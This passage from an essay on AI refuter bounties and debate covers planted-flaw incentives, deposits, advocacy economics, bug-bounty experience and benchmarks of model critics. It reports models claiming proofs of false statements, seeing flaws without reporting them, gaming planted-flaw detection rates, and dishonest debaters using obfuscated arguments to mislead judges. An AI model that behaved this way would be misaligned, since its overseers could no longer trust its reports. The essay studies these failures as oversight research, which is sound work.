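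All this depends on the planted flaws resembling the real ones. The office might plant a flaw by deleting the step about suppliers from the repaired reserve rule, which checks everything a reserve depends on. But somebody has to think of a flaw before planting it, so the planted flaws will leave out the kinds nobody has imagined. A clumsy deletion may also leave a gap in the explanation that gives the flaw away.

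A refuter could exploit the difference between planted and real flaws. Suppose a cheap search costing 2 finds half of the planted flaws and none of the real ones. At a bounty of 80, this search makes an average profit of 6 per concept, while the thorough search only breaks even. The refuter will then look for signs of tampering, and its measured detection rate will be 50% even though it finds no real flaws.

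The office knows which flaws it planted, so it can pay different prices for the two kinds. To make the thorough search as attractive as the cheap one, it has to pay at least 320 for each unplanted flaw, and 20 for each planted flaw is then enough for the refuter to break even. So planting stops being a way to lower the price of real counterexamples once the refuter can tell which kind of flaw a search will find. (Truebit weights its prizes the other way, with large payments for forced errors and modest ones for the rest, because it expects few errors apart from those it forces.)

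### How large a deposit deters false refutations?

A bounty also rewards anyone who can talk the judge into accepting a baseless claim. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) pairs rewards for finding errors with penalties for false alarms, and the simplest penalty is a deposit $D$ that the refuter loses when the judge rejects its claim. If the judge wrongly upholds a share $f$ of baseless claims, inventing one earns $fB$ on average and costs $(1-f)D$. It loses money when

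$$D > \frac{fB}{1-f}$$

With $f$ at 5%, the deposit must exceed about 21 when the bounty is 400, and about 4 when planted errors have reduced the bounty to 80. The deposit must be much larger if the judge is easier to fool. At a bounty of 400, it must exceed 100 if the judge upholds one baseless claim in five, and 400 if the judge upholds half of them. Experiments are needed to find out whether a judge who has only just learned the concept can keep $f$ low.

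The minimum deposit deters refuters from submitting made-up claims, but not claims that are very unlikely to succeed. A refuter that thinks its claim has a probability $r$ of success expects to gain by submitting it whenever $r$ exceeds $D/(B+D)$. For a bounty of 400 and a deposit of 21, the threshold is about 5%. An office that wants only claims with at least an even chance of success has to set the deposit as high as the bounty.

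But honest refuters also lose their deposits when the judge wrongly rejects their claims. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of valid refutations. To break even, an honest refuter now needs a bounty of about 447, and the matching deposit rises to about 24. The increase is modest because this judge is usually right. If the judge can't follow subtle arguments, valid claims about subtle errors will fail most often, and a large deposit will discourage the refutations the office most needs.

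Truebit assumes that its judges never make either kind of mistake. The Solver and the challenger each record the state of the computation at many points and find the first interval on which their records disagree. They repeat this within that interval until they disagree about only one step, which the judges recompute. The hospital dispute narrows in the same way to a comparison of two fuel contracts, but a dispute about definitions doesn't.

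Human judges may also treat the same claim differently depending on who makes it. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of software bug bounties, found that high-reputation reporters received more favourable outcomes than low-reputation ones, even when their reports were nearly identical. The finding covers verdicts in general, so it doesn't show how often either group was paid for baseless reports. But if a well-known refuter could win with 15% of its baseless claims, its deposit would have to be 71 instead of 21. Hiding the refuter's name from the judge would be simpler than raising the deposit.

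### Why pay an opponent?

The office could ask the teacher to look for flaws in its own concept instead of having a rival argue against it. Economists have studied when it is better to pay adversaries to argue against each other, and their answers depend on what the adversaries can do with evidence.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider parties who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. If the decision-maker is shrewd and well informed, one interested party may be enough for a sound decision. A reviewer who knows that the teacher must have tested the reserve rule on plans with shared suppliers will take silence about the results as bad news. The teacher then has to publish the results unless they are as bad as the reviewer already assumes.

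That reasoning fails for a reviewer who has never thought about shared suppliers, because such a reviewer won't notice the teacher's silence about them. Milgrom and Roberts show that competition can make up for some of this ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A refuter who gains from exposing the results the teacher left out will bring them up. Competition alone is not generally enough for a naive decision-maker, who may also need to be sceptical where interests overlap.

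Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already hold the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will search for it. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, describe a version of Dewatripont and Tirole's model in which there may be evidence for a change in one direction, the other, both or neither. The decision-maker can reward agents only for the decision that results. Evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the status quo in place, as happens when nobody finds anything.

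It is hard to motivate one agent to search both sides by rewarding it only when the decision changes, because findings on opposite sides cancel. Suppose each search costs 10 and has a 25% chance of finding something. The agent earns the reward 25% of the time if it searches one side and 37.5% of the time if it searches both. The second search adds only 12.5 percentage points, so the reward must be at least 80 to cover its cost. At that reward, the agent is paid 30 on average for work that costs 20. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would not improve the agent's chance of earning the reward, so no reward based only on the decision would get it to search both sides.

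With an advocate on each side, neither has to undermine its own case. Each advocate wins 18.75% of the time, when it finds evidence and the other does not. A reward of about 53 covers each advocate's cost, and the decision-maker pays the two an average of 20 in total. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the comparison to contracts that also pay for the information itself, and again finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

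The size of the bounty also depends on whether the two sides search at the same time or in turn. Beniers and colleagues show that when two advocates search over the same two periods, an early discovery by one can remove the other's reason to continue, so the decision-maker must pay more than the searches cost to keep both searching. If one advocate goes first, the decision-maker can set the second one's reward after seeing what the first has found. In their notation, that reward is $K/(\alpha q)$, where $K$ is the cost of the search, $\alpha$ the chance that there is something to find and $q$ the chance of finding it. This is the same as the break-even bounty. The teaching scheme is already sequential, because a refuter can't attack a concept before the teacher has stated it. The drawback of searching in turn is a slower decision or a less complete search.

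These results favour a separate refuter, but they come from a model in which agents can neither forge nor conceal evidence, which is the behaviour deposits are meant to prevent. The model's decision-maker also understands any evidence produced, while a judge dealing with an unfamiliar concept may not. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* drops the assumption of honesty and treats the cost of producing evidence as dependent on how a person has behaved. Unforgeable evidence is then rarely the best choice, even when it is available. By that logic, a judge should ask refuters for evidence that is easy to supply if the flaw is real and hard to fake if it isn't, such as copies of both fuel contracts.

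### ERROR, a bounty for published research

Most readers lack the means to check published research, and taught concepts have much the same problem. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* gives the example of a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which influenced austerity policies in Europe. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to replicate the results for a class assignment and found a spreadsheet error.

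The ERROR programme pays investigators to look for errors in influential papers, beginning with psychology, and pays more for more serious errors. According to George Washington University's *European academics seeking investigators* (2024), Malte Elson and Ruben Arslan launched it in February 2024 with an initial fund of 250,000 Swiss francs (about $285,000). In *The ERROR project*, a letter that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog, Elson reported that the programme had published four complete reviews, one of which found a major error affecting a core conclusion. He planned about 100 reviews over four years. If the initial fund had to cover them all, it would provide 2,500 francs per paper.

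Four papers are too few to estimate how often research is wrong. They are also a selected group, because ERROR examines a paper only if its authors agree, and authors who doubt their own results have good reason to refuse. Still, ERROR's payment rules differ from a pure bounty in ways a teaching scheme could copy. Elson expects most papers to contain some errors and pays for minor ones too, so investigators don't depend on a rare large prize. Authors also receive a bonus, which in *ERЯOR*, a talk by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, depends on their work proving reliable. This gives them a reason to cooperate.

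A commenter on Gelman's blog asked what would stop an author from making a deliberate mistake and splitting the reward with a friend who reports it. The organisers answered that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose the reviewers, and that few people would damage an influential paper for a few thousand francs. An AI teacher has no career to protect, so the office would have to penalise the teacher more for a proven flaw than it rewards the refuter for finding it.

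Elson and colleagues also want to find out whether paying people to find errors is worth the money. They plan to count the running costs, the grants that build on flawed research, and the better ideas that go unfunded as a result. A planning office would need a similar estimate of what an undetected flaw costs to judge whether a bounty of 400 is too high or far too low.

### What AI did to software bounties

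Software companies have paid for bug reports for much longer, and their recent experience shows what happens when claims take little effort to make. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, started their bounty in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the bounty would stop on 31 January 2026 in an attempt to reduce what he called "terror reporting". According to a summary of his announcement by the website CoClaw, the bounty paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each, not counting the time the maintainers spent reading reports.

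Curl ended its bounty programme because of bad-faith reports, not the money it paid out. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blames a bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The deposit formula explains why the incentives were too strong. The top reward was $10,000, so if even one fabricated report in a thousand had won it, each would have been worth $10 on average to its sender. A language model can write such a report for less than that, and without a deposit, the sender loses nothing when the maintainers reject it.

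Removing the bounty may not drive away the best human searchers. In etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, security researcher Joshua Rogers said that the real incentive for finding a flaw in curl was fame, and that $10,000 meant little to someone capable of finding a critical one. Fame motivates an AI refuter only if its designers include it in the reward, so a teaching scheme can't rely on fame to replace a bounty.

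The security company Sophos kept its bounty, with rewards of up to $80,000. In *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, Sophos reports that the ratio of valid to invalid reports had always been fairly low and that AI had made this much worse. Staff have to filter out duplicates, false positives and reports outside the programme's scope. They also disagree with reporters about whether a flaw can be reproduced and how serious it is, which is one reason Sophos runs the programme through an outside platform.

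For the planning office, that filtering could cost as much as the bounties. If a verdict costs 20 and half of all claims are valid, the office spends 40 on verdicts for each valid counterexample. If only one claim in 20 is valid, it spends 400, which doubles the total price of a counterexample at the original bounty. With a deposit of 21, the office would recover 399 of that from the 19 failed claims. This is a reason to set the deposit to at least the cost of a verdict, even when a smaller one would deter fabrication.

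AI searches can also produce useful reports in large numbers. In August 2026, the public dashboard of an AI-assisted bug-finding drive by Trail of Bits, a security firm, listed 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision. The remaining 1,357 are labelled "reported + confirmed", but the total includes reports that maintainers closed on first inspection, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the dashboard. The count of merged fixes is the most reliable, because a maintainer judged each repair worth adopting. Refuters could likewise be required to submit a repaired rule with each counterexample, and receive part of the bounty only if the repair works on new cases.

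## Can current models find subtle errors in another model's work?

The planning office assumed in its budget that a thorough search finds half of the flaws. Whether an AI refuter can search that well depends on what it is checking. Models can now find a failing case for a good share of subtly wrong computer programs, and the best reviewing systems find most of the errors that researchers plant in scientific papers. Nobody seems to have measured how often models detect flaws in a concept explained in ordinary language.

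### The first trained critics

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in short summaries, including some that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but even they seemed to contain information about an answer's flaws that they did not state. Work from 2026 has found the same thing.

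*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to review computer code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and describe each one as if they had found it in a review, which gave the researchers known errors to score critiques against. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. On errors ChatGPT had made by itself, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these and caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone.

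These critics read a piece of work and commented on it. Many later critics run the code they are criticising, search for evidence, or write proofs that software can check. Researchers can then score a refuter on whether the flaw it reports is real, which is a better measure than whether a person liked the critique.

### Breaking programs that pass ordinary tests

Programs make the cleanest test because anyone can run them and see what they do. In February 2025, researchers in Hyderabad and Tübingen released REFUTE, a benchmark of recent wrong submissions to Codeforces, a programming contest website. Human experts had already found a counterexample to each submission, meaning an input on which it fails. The model under test reads the problem and the wrong program, then writes code to generate a counterexample. The benchmark checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, then runs both the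 wrong program and a correct one that the model has not seen. The counterexample succeeds if the outputs differ.

In the researchers' illustration, a program packs a bag that holds 9 kg by taking the items with the highest value per kilogram first. Given one 7 kg item worth \$8 and three 3 kg items worth \$3 each, it takes the \$8 item and has no room for anything else. The three small items would fill the bag exactly and are together worth \$9. The model only has to supply the case $x$. The wrong program supplies $h(x)$, and the correct program supplies $c(x)$, which the planning office doesn't have.

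The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3-mini with code-execution feedback, found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the wrong submissions. The researchers estimated from its contest rating that it could solve up to 48% of the same problems from scratch. Seeing the correct program didn't close the gap. When the researchers told models to try structured random inputs, most did worse overall, but they found counterexamples for a further 6% of submissions that they had previously failed to break. So the models failed partly because of how they searched for counterexamples.

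Newer models do much better on a similar task. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent to attack contest programs that pass one set of tests but fail the stricter official set. These programs closely resemble a taught concept with a subtle error. The agent can run the target program, do calculations in Python and revise its attack after a failed attempt.

| Model | Programs broken, with reasoning | Programs broken, reasoning switched off |
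|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.4% | not reported |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.4% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 35.7% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.6% | 10.0% |

These figures don't show that models became seven times better in a year, because Shi and colleagues chose their targets differently, gave the models more tools, and counted a program as broken if it ran too slowly or used too much memory. The comparison within the table is safer. Switching off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning cut its successes by almost two thirds, which suggests that the model works out where a program will fail rather than just recalling standard tricky inputs.

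About 15% of the wrong programs in the study had passed the existing tests, and about 4% still passed after Shi and colleagues added the agent's counterexamples. The share of correct programs that passed fell by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so false refutations were very rare, as one would expect when a trusted program supplies the right answers. However, the agent knew that every program it attacked was wrong, whereas an AI trying to refute taught concepts would spend most of its time on correct ones.

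### Counterexamples that software can check

A proof checker can confirm a mathematical counterexample without a trusted answer key. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to find counterexamples and prove them in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and results already proved.

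Training needed a large supply of false statements. The researchers started with about 322,000 proven theorems of the form "whenever $H_1$ and $H_2$ hold for $x$, so does $C$", and removed one condition at a time. Take the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. If you remove "greater than 2", the statement becomes false, and the number 2 is the counterexample. In general, dropping $H_1$ leaves the task of proving that

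$$\exists x:\; H_2(x) \wedge \neg C(x)$$

which means that some $x$ meets the remaining condition and breaks the conclusion. This produced about 575,000 problems. Some have no counterexample, because a condition that one proof uses may still be unnecessary for the theorem.

The reserve rule is also a sound rule with one condition missing, namely that no single mishap can take out two reserves.

Li and colleagues used two small models, one to propose a counterexample and one to write its proof. At first, the models had no successes on hard problems to learn from, so the researchers added an easier target. Any counterexample must violate the condition dropped from the original theorem, because otherwise the theorem would apply to it. For instance, if the dropped condition is $x > 2$, the number 2 violates it. A proof that some $x$ violates the dropped condition received a reward of 0.2, and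 a proof of the full counterexample received 0.8. The researchers then trained both models on the successful attempts, weighted by these rewards, and repeated the process for 56 rounds. With the partial reward, the models solved about 49% of validation problems on the first attempt, compared with 43% without it.

In a single attempt, the trained pair solved 49.8% of the machine-made problems held back from the training set, while the best existing theorem-proving model in the comparison solved 25.4%. On 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples, the trained pair solved 222 at the first attempt and the best existing model solved 127. The researchers also tested each trained model with an untrained partner, which shows where the improvement came from.

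| Which model had the training | Machine-made problems solved | Textbook problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.2% | 14.1% |
| Only the one that proposes counterexamples | 30.9% | 15.2% |
| Only the one that writes proofs | 47.2% | 19.1% |
| Both | 49.8% | 20.9% |

Most of the gain came from better proof writing. This is a little disappointing for anyone hoping to train a better refuter, since the planning office mainly needs a model that can come up with the fuel depot. The test may understate what the proposing model learned, though, because a correct counterexample scores nothing if the model paired with it can't prove it.

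Lean's formal checking rejects invalid arguments however persuasive they are, so training can reward hundreds of thousands of attempts without a human judge and without false refutations of the statement as written. But Lean checks only the statement it receives, and a worked example in an earlier draft of the paper stated the target incorrectly. The theorem concluded that a certain term of a sequence is never 523, so a counterexample needed that term to be 523. The draft instead asked for a term different from 523, and labelled a sequence with 0 in that place as a correct answer. Li and colleagues thank a reader, Terry Ding, for pointing out the error and have since corrected it. They do not report rerunning the training or the tests, so the 49.8% deserves some caution.

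Counterexamples can expose some translation errors of this kind. Li and colleagues collected 3,000 problems that software had translated into Lean and nobody had since proved. The trained pair proved 174 of the translations false at the first attempt, compared with 111 for the best existing model. To use the same method, the planning office would first have to define "plan", "reserve" and "failure" precisely enough for Lean, and a mistake in those definitions could hide the flaw.

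### Searching without knowing whether there is a flaw

A refuter in the planning office would not know in advance whether a concept is flawed. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) put models in that position by drawing 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove or refute each one, or to report that it could do neither. They gave the conjectures it left unresolved to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro.

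Together, the models offered counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. Fresh copies of each model then reviewed that model's answers, accepting 84% overall. No expert checked the answers, and a model reviewing its own work may miss mistakes, so the 70 counterexamples are unconfirmed.

Many of the counterexamples rely on loose wording in the conjectures. Although the models were instructed to read each conjecture as its authors intended, they refuted one with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another with a one-point graph. The model called the second a "literal counterexample". The reviewing model attributed a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two rounds to imprecise statements, and classed about 60% of them as examples that a specialist would routinely try. The third round produced only six counterexamples, but five needed a less obvious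 construction.

A mathematician may fairly dismiss a one-point graph as a counterexample, because specialists know which trivial cases a conjecture leaves out. A reviewer who has just learned a teacher's rule doesn't know which cases to exclude, and may well apply the rule to one where it fails. So a refuter that attacks the exact wording of a taught concept can be useful even when its counterexample is mathematically uninteresting.

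The searches were also cheap, at a median of about \$0.97 for a first attempt, so an office would probably spend far more on deciding whether the counterexamples were valid than on finding them.

Jenne and colleagues explicitly invited the models to refute. Without that invitation, most models seem much less critical. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, reports that models asked to prove false statements claimed to have done so in the large majority of cases. GPT-5.5 scored 72% on this test, while many others scored below 20%. An office that only asks a second AI to explain or support a concept therefore can't treat its agreement as a check.

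Skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee skill at spotting flawed ones either. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) tests models on 25 sound engineering problems and 30 with a built-in flaw. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the sound problems but rejected only 7 of the flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. Across all the models tested, the two abilities still tended to rise together (rank correlation 0.70). A second round of data collection did not reproduce a difference between Opus 4.8 and its successor, so any one model's score may be unstable.

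As that paper's title suggests, a model can see a flaw and still not report it. *ProReviewer* (2026), which tests AI reviewers of scientific papers, found the same failure: some errors appeared in the system's working log but not in its final review. Rewarding refutations might get the model to report such errors, because it has already done the hard part, which is finding them. Rewards would help less with errors the model never noticed, unless they also changed how it searched.

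### Errors in proofs and published papers

A proof in ordinary mathematical prose is harder to check than one in Lean, because the checker has to judge whether each step is convincing. According to *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), frontier models still miss critical errors in advanced proofs, and the models that write the best proofs are not always the best at checking them. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small models accepted faulty proofs more often than frontier models, by an average of 13.3 percentage points. Their rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

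That study also shows that a high detection rate can be misleading. One strict set of instructions reduced the share of faulty proofs accepted to almost zero for most models, but a model that rejects nearly every proof would achieve the same result without finding any errors. To check whether a model found the actual error, researchers need to know where each proof goes wrong, and the study's datasets did not record this.

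Studies of whole scientific papers usually avoid this problem by planting errors in known locations. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this with papers in astrophysics and machine learning. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors in 10 papers, and cites similar work by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago. *ProReviewer* used 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Google instead tested its system on 29 known errors in the proofs and equations of 26 real papers.

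| Errors | Best system reported | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in astrophysics papers | Skepthical, an AI reviewing system | 71% |
| Planted in machine-learning papers | GPT-5.5 with a structured procedure | 81% |
| Planted in papers from eight subject classes (Tan's group) | The group's best configuration | 72% |
| Real errors in proofs and equations | Google's Paper Assistant Tool | 90% |
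| Planted in findings, results or conclusions | ProReviewer, built on a small 8-billion-parameter model | 27% |

The strongest systems still perform fairly well as errors become less obvious. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the three leading systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors. Reviewers built on open-weights models, which anyone can download, found fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. Tools also helped, and the best result on numerical errors in astrophysics, 91%, came from a system based on Claude Code that wrote and ran its own checks in Python.

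Google's 90% is encouraging because people had made those errors by accident. But that is 26 of 29 errors, on a benchmark that Google narrowed to mathematics and computer science and used to evaluate its own product. Without the tool's extra rounds of reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half of them. The errors had also led to retractions, so they were serious and visible enough that someone had already found them. The model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

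Other evidence about accidental errors comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. Experts wrote the problems and had every reason to get the answers right. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) records that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch reported errors in 42% of the 350 problems, revising 135 and removing 12. These figures don't give a detection rate, because the two reviews may have flagged different problems or defined errors differently. Still, the AI-assisted review evidently pointed to real and widespread errors in work that specialists had prepared.

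### How often do models invent errors?

An office needs to know the rate of false alarms as well as the detection rates for scientific papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* did not measure false alarms, but it warns that AI reviewers are known to raise illogical or fake objections. Measuring false alarms properly would require experts to check every objection by hand.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether published articles contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the eight journals. Nobody knows how many of the articles did contain clear errors, but the choice of model affected the answer much more than the choice of journal, which suggests that the answers depended largely on how readily each model answers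 yes. A model like Gemma would score nearly 100% on a yes-or-no test of whether each flawed article contained an error.

Suppose 5% of taught concepts are flawed and a refuter finds 70% of the flaws, which is about what the leading systems achieve on planted errors. Among 1,000 concepts, it finds 35 of the 50 flawed ones. If it also claims to find flaws in 10% of the 950 sound concepts, it makes 95 false claims, so nearly three quarters of its refutations are wrong. If it does so for half of them, it makes 475 false claims. A judge would still have to pick out the 35 correct refutations, and critiques may or may not help with that.

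### Flawed concepts in ordinary language

*ProReviewer*'s planted errors are the closest thing in these studies to mistakes in a conceptual claim, because they change what a paper concludes. The best system found only 27% of them. This may be partly because it used a small model, so the type of error isn't the only difference between its score and those of GPT-5.5. It often missed errors about the direction of cause and effect, such as treating a result as the cause of whatever produced it. A concept for judging plans could easily contain a mistake like that.

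Even planted errors in conclusions tend to leave evidence in the same document. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples of how researchers plant them. They change a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the abstract but leave the original figure in the results. They also change "performs comparably to prior methods" to a claim of beating every earlier method, or reverse a statement about the data while other passages still support the original. A careful reader can find all of these errors by comparing passages.

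The reserve rule, once the teacher has fixed its terms, contains no such contradiction. A refuter has to bring up the shared fuel depot from its own knowledge of how hospitals get their fuel. High scores for spotting contradictions within a paper are weak evidence of that ability. The contest programs are better evidence, because a wrong program can also be consistent, but there the refuter can run the program and has the exact conditions that a correct answer must meet.

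Some newer systems look outside the text for evidence against a claim. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) pairs a Searcher, which proposes answers to difficult research questions, with several Falsifiers that search the web for reasons to reject them. Each Falsifier works separately, lists the conditions that an answer fails to meet, and returns a verdict of "reject", "survive" or "uncertain". The Searcher drops rejected answers and investigates whatever remains unresolved. The paper reports better performance on five search benchmarks. However, the Falsifiers are the Searcher's partners and gain nothing from defeating it. Training also relies on questions with known answers, so the system learns to refute claims about settled facts.

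A new concept may have a subtle flaw, such as a boundary drawn in slightly the wrong place or a condition nobody thought to state. No published study appears to have measured how many such flaws an AI refuter finds when they are planted in taught concepts, or how often it attacks a sound concept. A figure of 70% or 80% from reviews of scientific papers is therefore a poor substitute for the detection rate in the planning office's calculations. Some flaws may also escape every available model, in which case adding more refuters would not help.

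## Does hearing both sides help a weaker judge spot an error?

If a refuter makes 130 claims about 1,000 concepts and 35 of the claims are correct, someone has to pick out the 35. In the planning office, that person knows less than both the teacher and the refuter. The best-studied way to help such a judge is a debate between two AIs. In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions far too hard to answer alone. In experiments, it has sometimes helped a good deal and sometimes not at all, and researchers now have some idea why.

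### How a debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. That AI wins and the other loses. Neither has to defend a false answer, since both may choose the same one. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

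"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side makes a statement that the judge can assess and the other side cannot answer. The judge never hears about beaches or the price of flights. A complete case for Bali would cover every such consideration, but the debate follows a single line of argument, with each side choosing the reply that seems strongest.

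The planning office could stage the same contest over the reserve rule. The teacher first claims that removing reserves one at a time gives the right verdict on every plan. The refuter replies that the rule wrongly clears the hospital. The teacher answers that if either generator fails, the other keeps the power on. The refuter says a flood at one fuel depot would stop both, and the teacher says the contractor's generator arrives with its own fuel. The refuter then points to the clause in the contractor's agreement that names the depot, and the judge reads it.

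By this stage, the judge doesn't have to decide whether the rule is sound in general. The teacher argued about the contractor's fuel instead of disputing that a flooded depot stops a generator or that a hospital without power has failed, so it conceded both points. The refuter also needs to disprove only one point in the teacher's case. Competitive debaters lose credit for leaving any argument unanswered. If the judge scored that way, a teacher could draw attention away from the depot by adding ten other arguments for the refuter to answer.

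The two sides can narrow a dispute about a quantity by repeatedly halving the set being counted. Suppose the teacher says that the rule misjudges 3 of the office's 1,024 old plans, when it really misjudges 20. The refuter asks how many of the mistakes are in each half of the files. The two answers must add up to 3, so at least one is too low. The refuter picks a half with too low a count, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten halvings, they disagree about a single plan. The judge has done ten small additions and examined one plan. Irving and colleagues use this method to check a count of the prime numbers below a very large limit, and Truebit narrows disputes about computations similarly.

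### What an ideal judge could settle

To find out how much a judge could settle with this method, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program, $H$, that labels a statement true or false. $H$ has to be fast, which in this theory means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If $H$ answers questions by itself, it can solve the class of problems called P. If one AI may offer it a solution to check, it can settle the larger class NP. With two AIs taking turns, the answer to a question $q$ is yes if

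$$\exists x_0\; \forall x_1\; \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, the first side can open with a statement that leaves it an answer to any reply the opponent makes, and so on each turn until $H$ accepts. If the number of turns may also grow as a power of the question's length, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

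The theorem assumes a judge that never makes a mistake about the last statement and debaters that can compute anything. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

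In these results, the liar had to name its false digit before the first move. When the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This supports making the teacher commit to a written rule before the attack begins. Most successful lies claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this is because the players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not show that a stroke of the 8 was missing. A badly chosen debate rule can therefore block a correct refutation.

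Neither side can fake a pixel, and the judge needs no special knowledge to see one. Irving and colleagues were less sure about people judging arguments. People may cling to what they already believe, a problem that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has since studied. Advanced arguments may also depend on concepts the judge doesn't understand. In one of their examples, a judge who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, can use logic alone to check whether one statement about "left adjoints" follows from three others. They expected readers to be uneasy about relying on such checks, and pointed out that much human reasoning uses concepts nobody can reduce to mechanical steps.

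### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The halving method works only if the refuter knows which half contains the lie. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which people acted as the debaters and the judge. It found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which both debaters knew was wrong although neither could say where the error was.

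The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that would support its answer and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then supports that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. If ten such claims each have an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000. The argument almost certainly contains a falsehood, but the debater doesn't need to know which claim is false, and no one else knows either.

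Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in code-breaking. Well-understood tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no factors below some number $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false. If an honest opponent could reliably tell which one, they could use the same skill to find the factors, which no known method can do.

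The same thing could happen in the planning office. A plan with 100 reserves has 4,950 pairs, any of which might fail together. Suppose the refuter has noticed that large plans approved under the rule fail more often than they should, so it is confident that this plan contains a bad pair. The teacher divides the pairs into blocks and says every block is safe. If exactly one pair is bad and the refuter has to guess which, it has a 1 in 4,950 chance of leading the judge to it. Otherwise the judge inspects a good pair and rules for the teacher.

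To the judge, this looks almost the same as a debate in which the plan is sound and the refuter wrongly insists that it has a flaw somewhere. Every pair the judge might check is good in the sound plan, and nearly every pair is good in the flawed one. The refuter's failure to locate a flaw is evidence against its claim only if the judge knows that it would have found any flaw that existed. Barnes and Christiano did not think that the RSA-2048 argument would fool a careful judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. The judge had no such warning with the physics arguments.

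The problem doesn't arise in the PSPACE theorem because perfect debaters could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with real debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters have the computing power to verify in full. Debate would then have no advantage over writing out the whole argument and having someone check every step.

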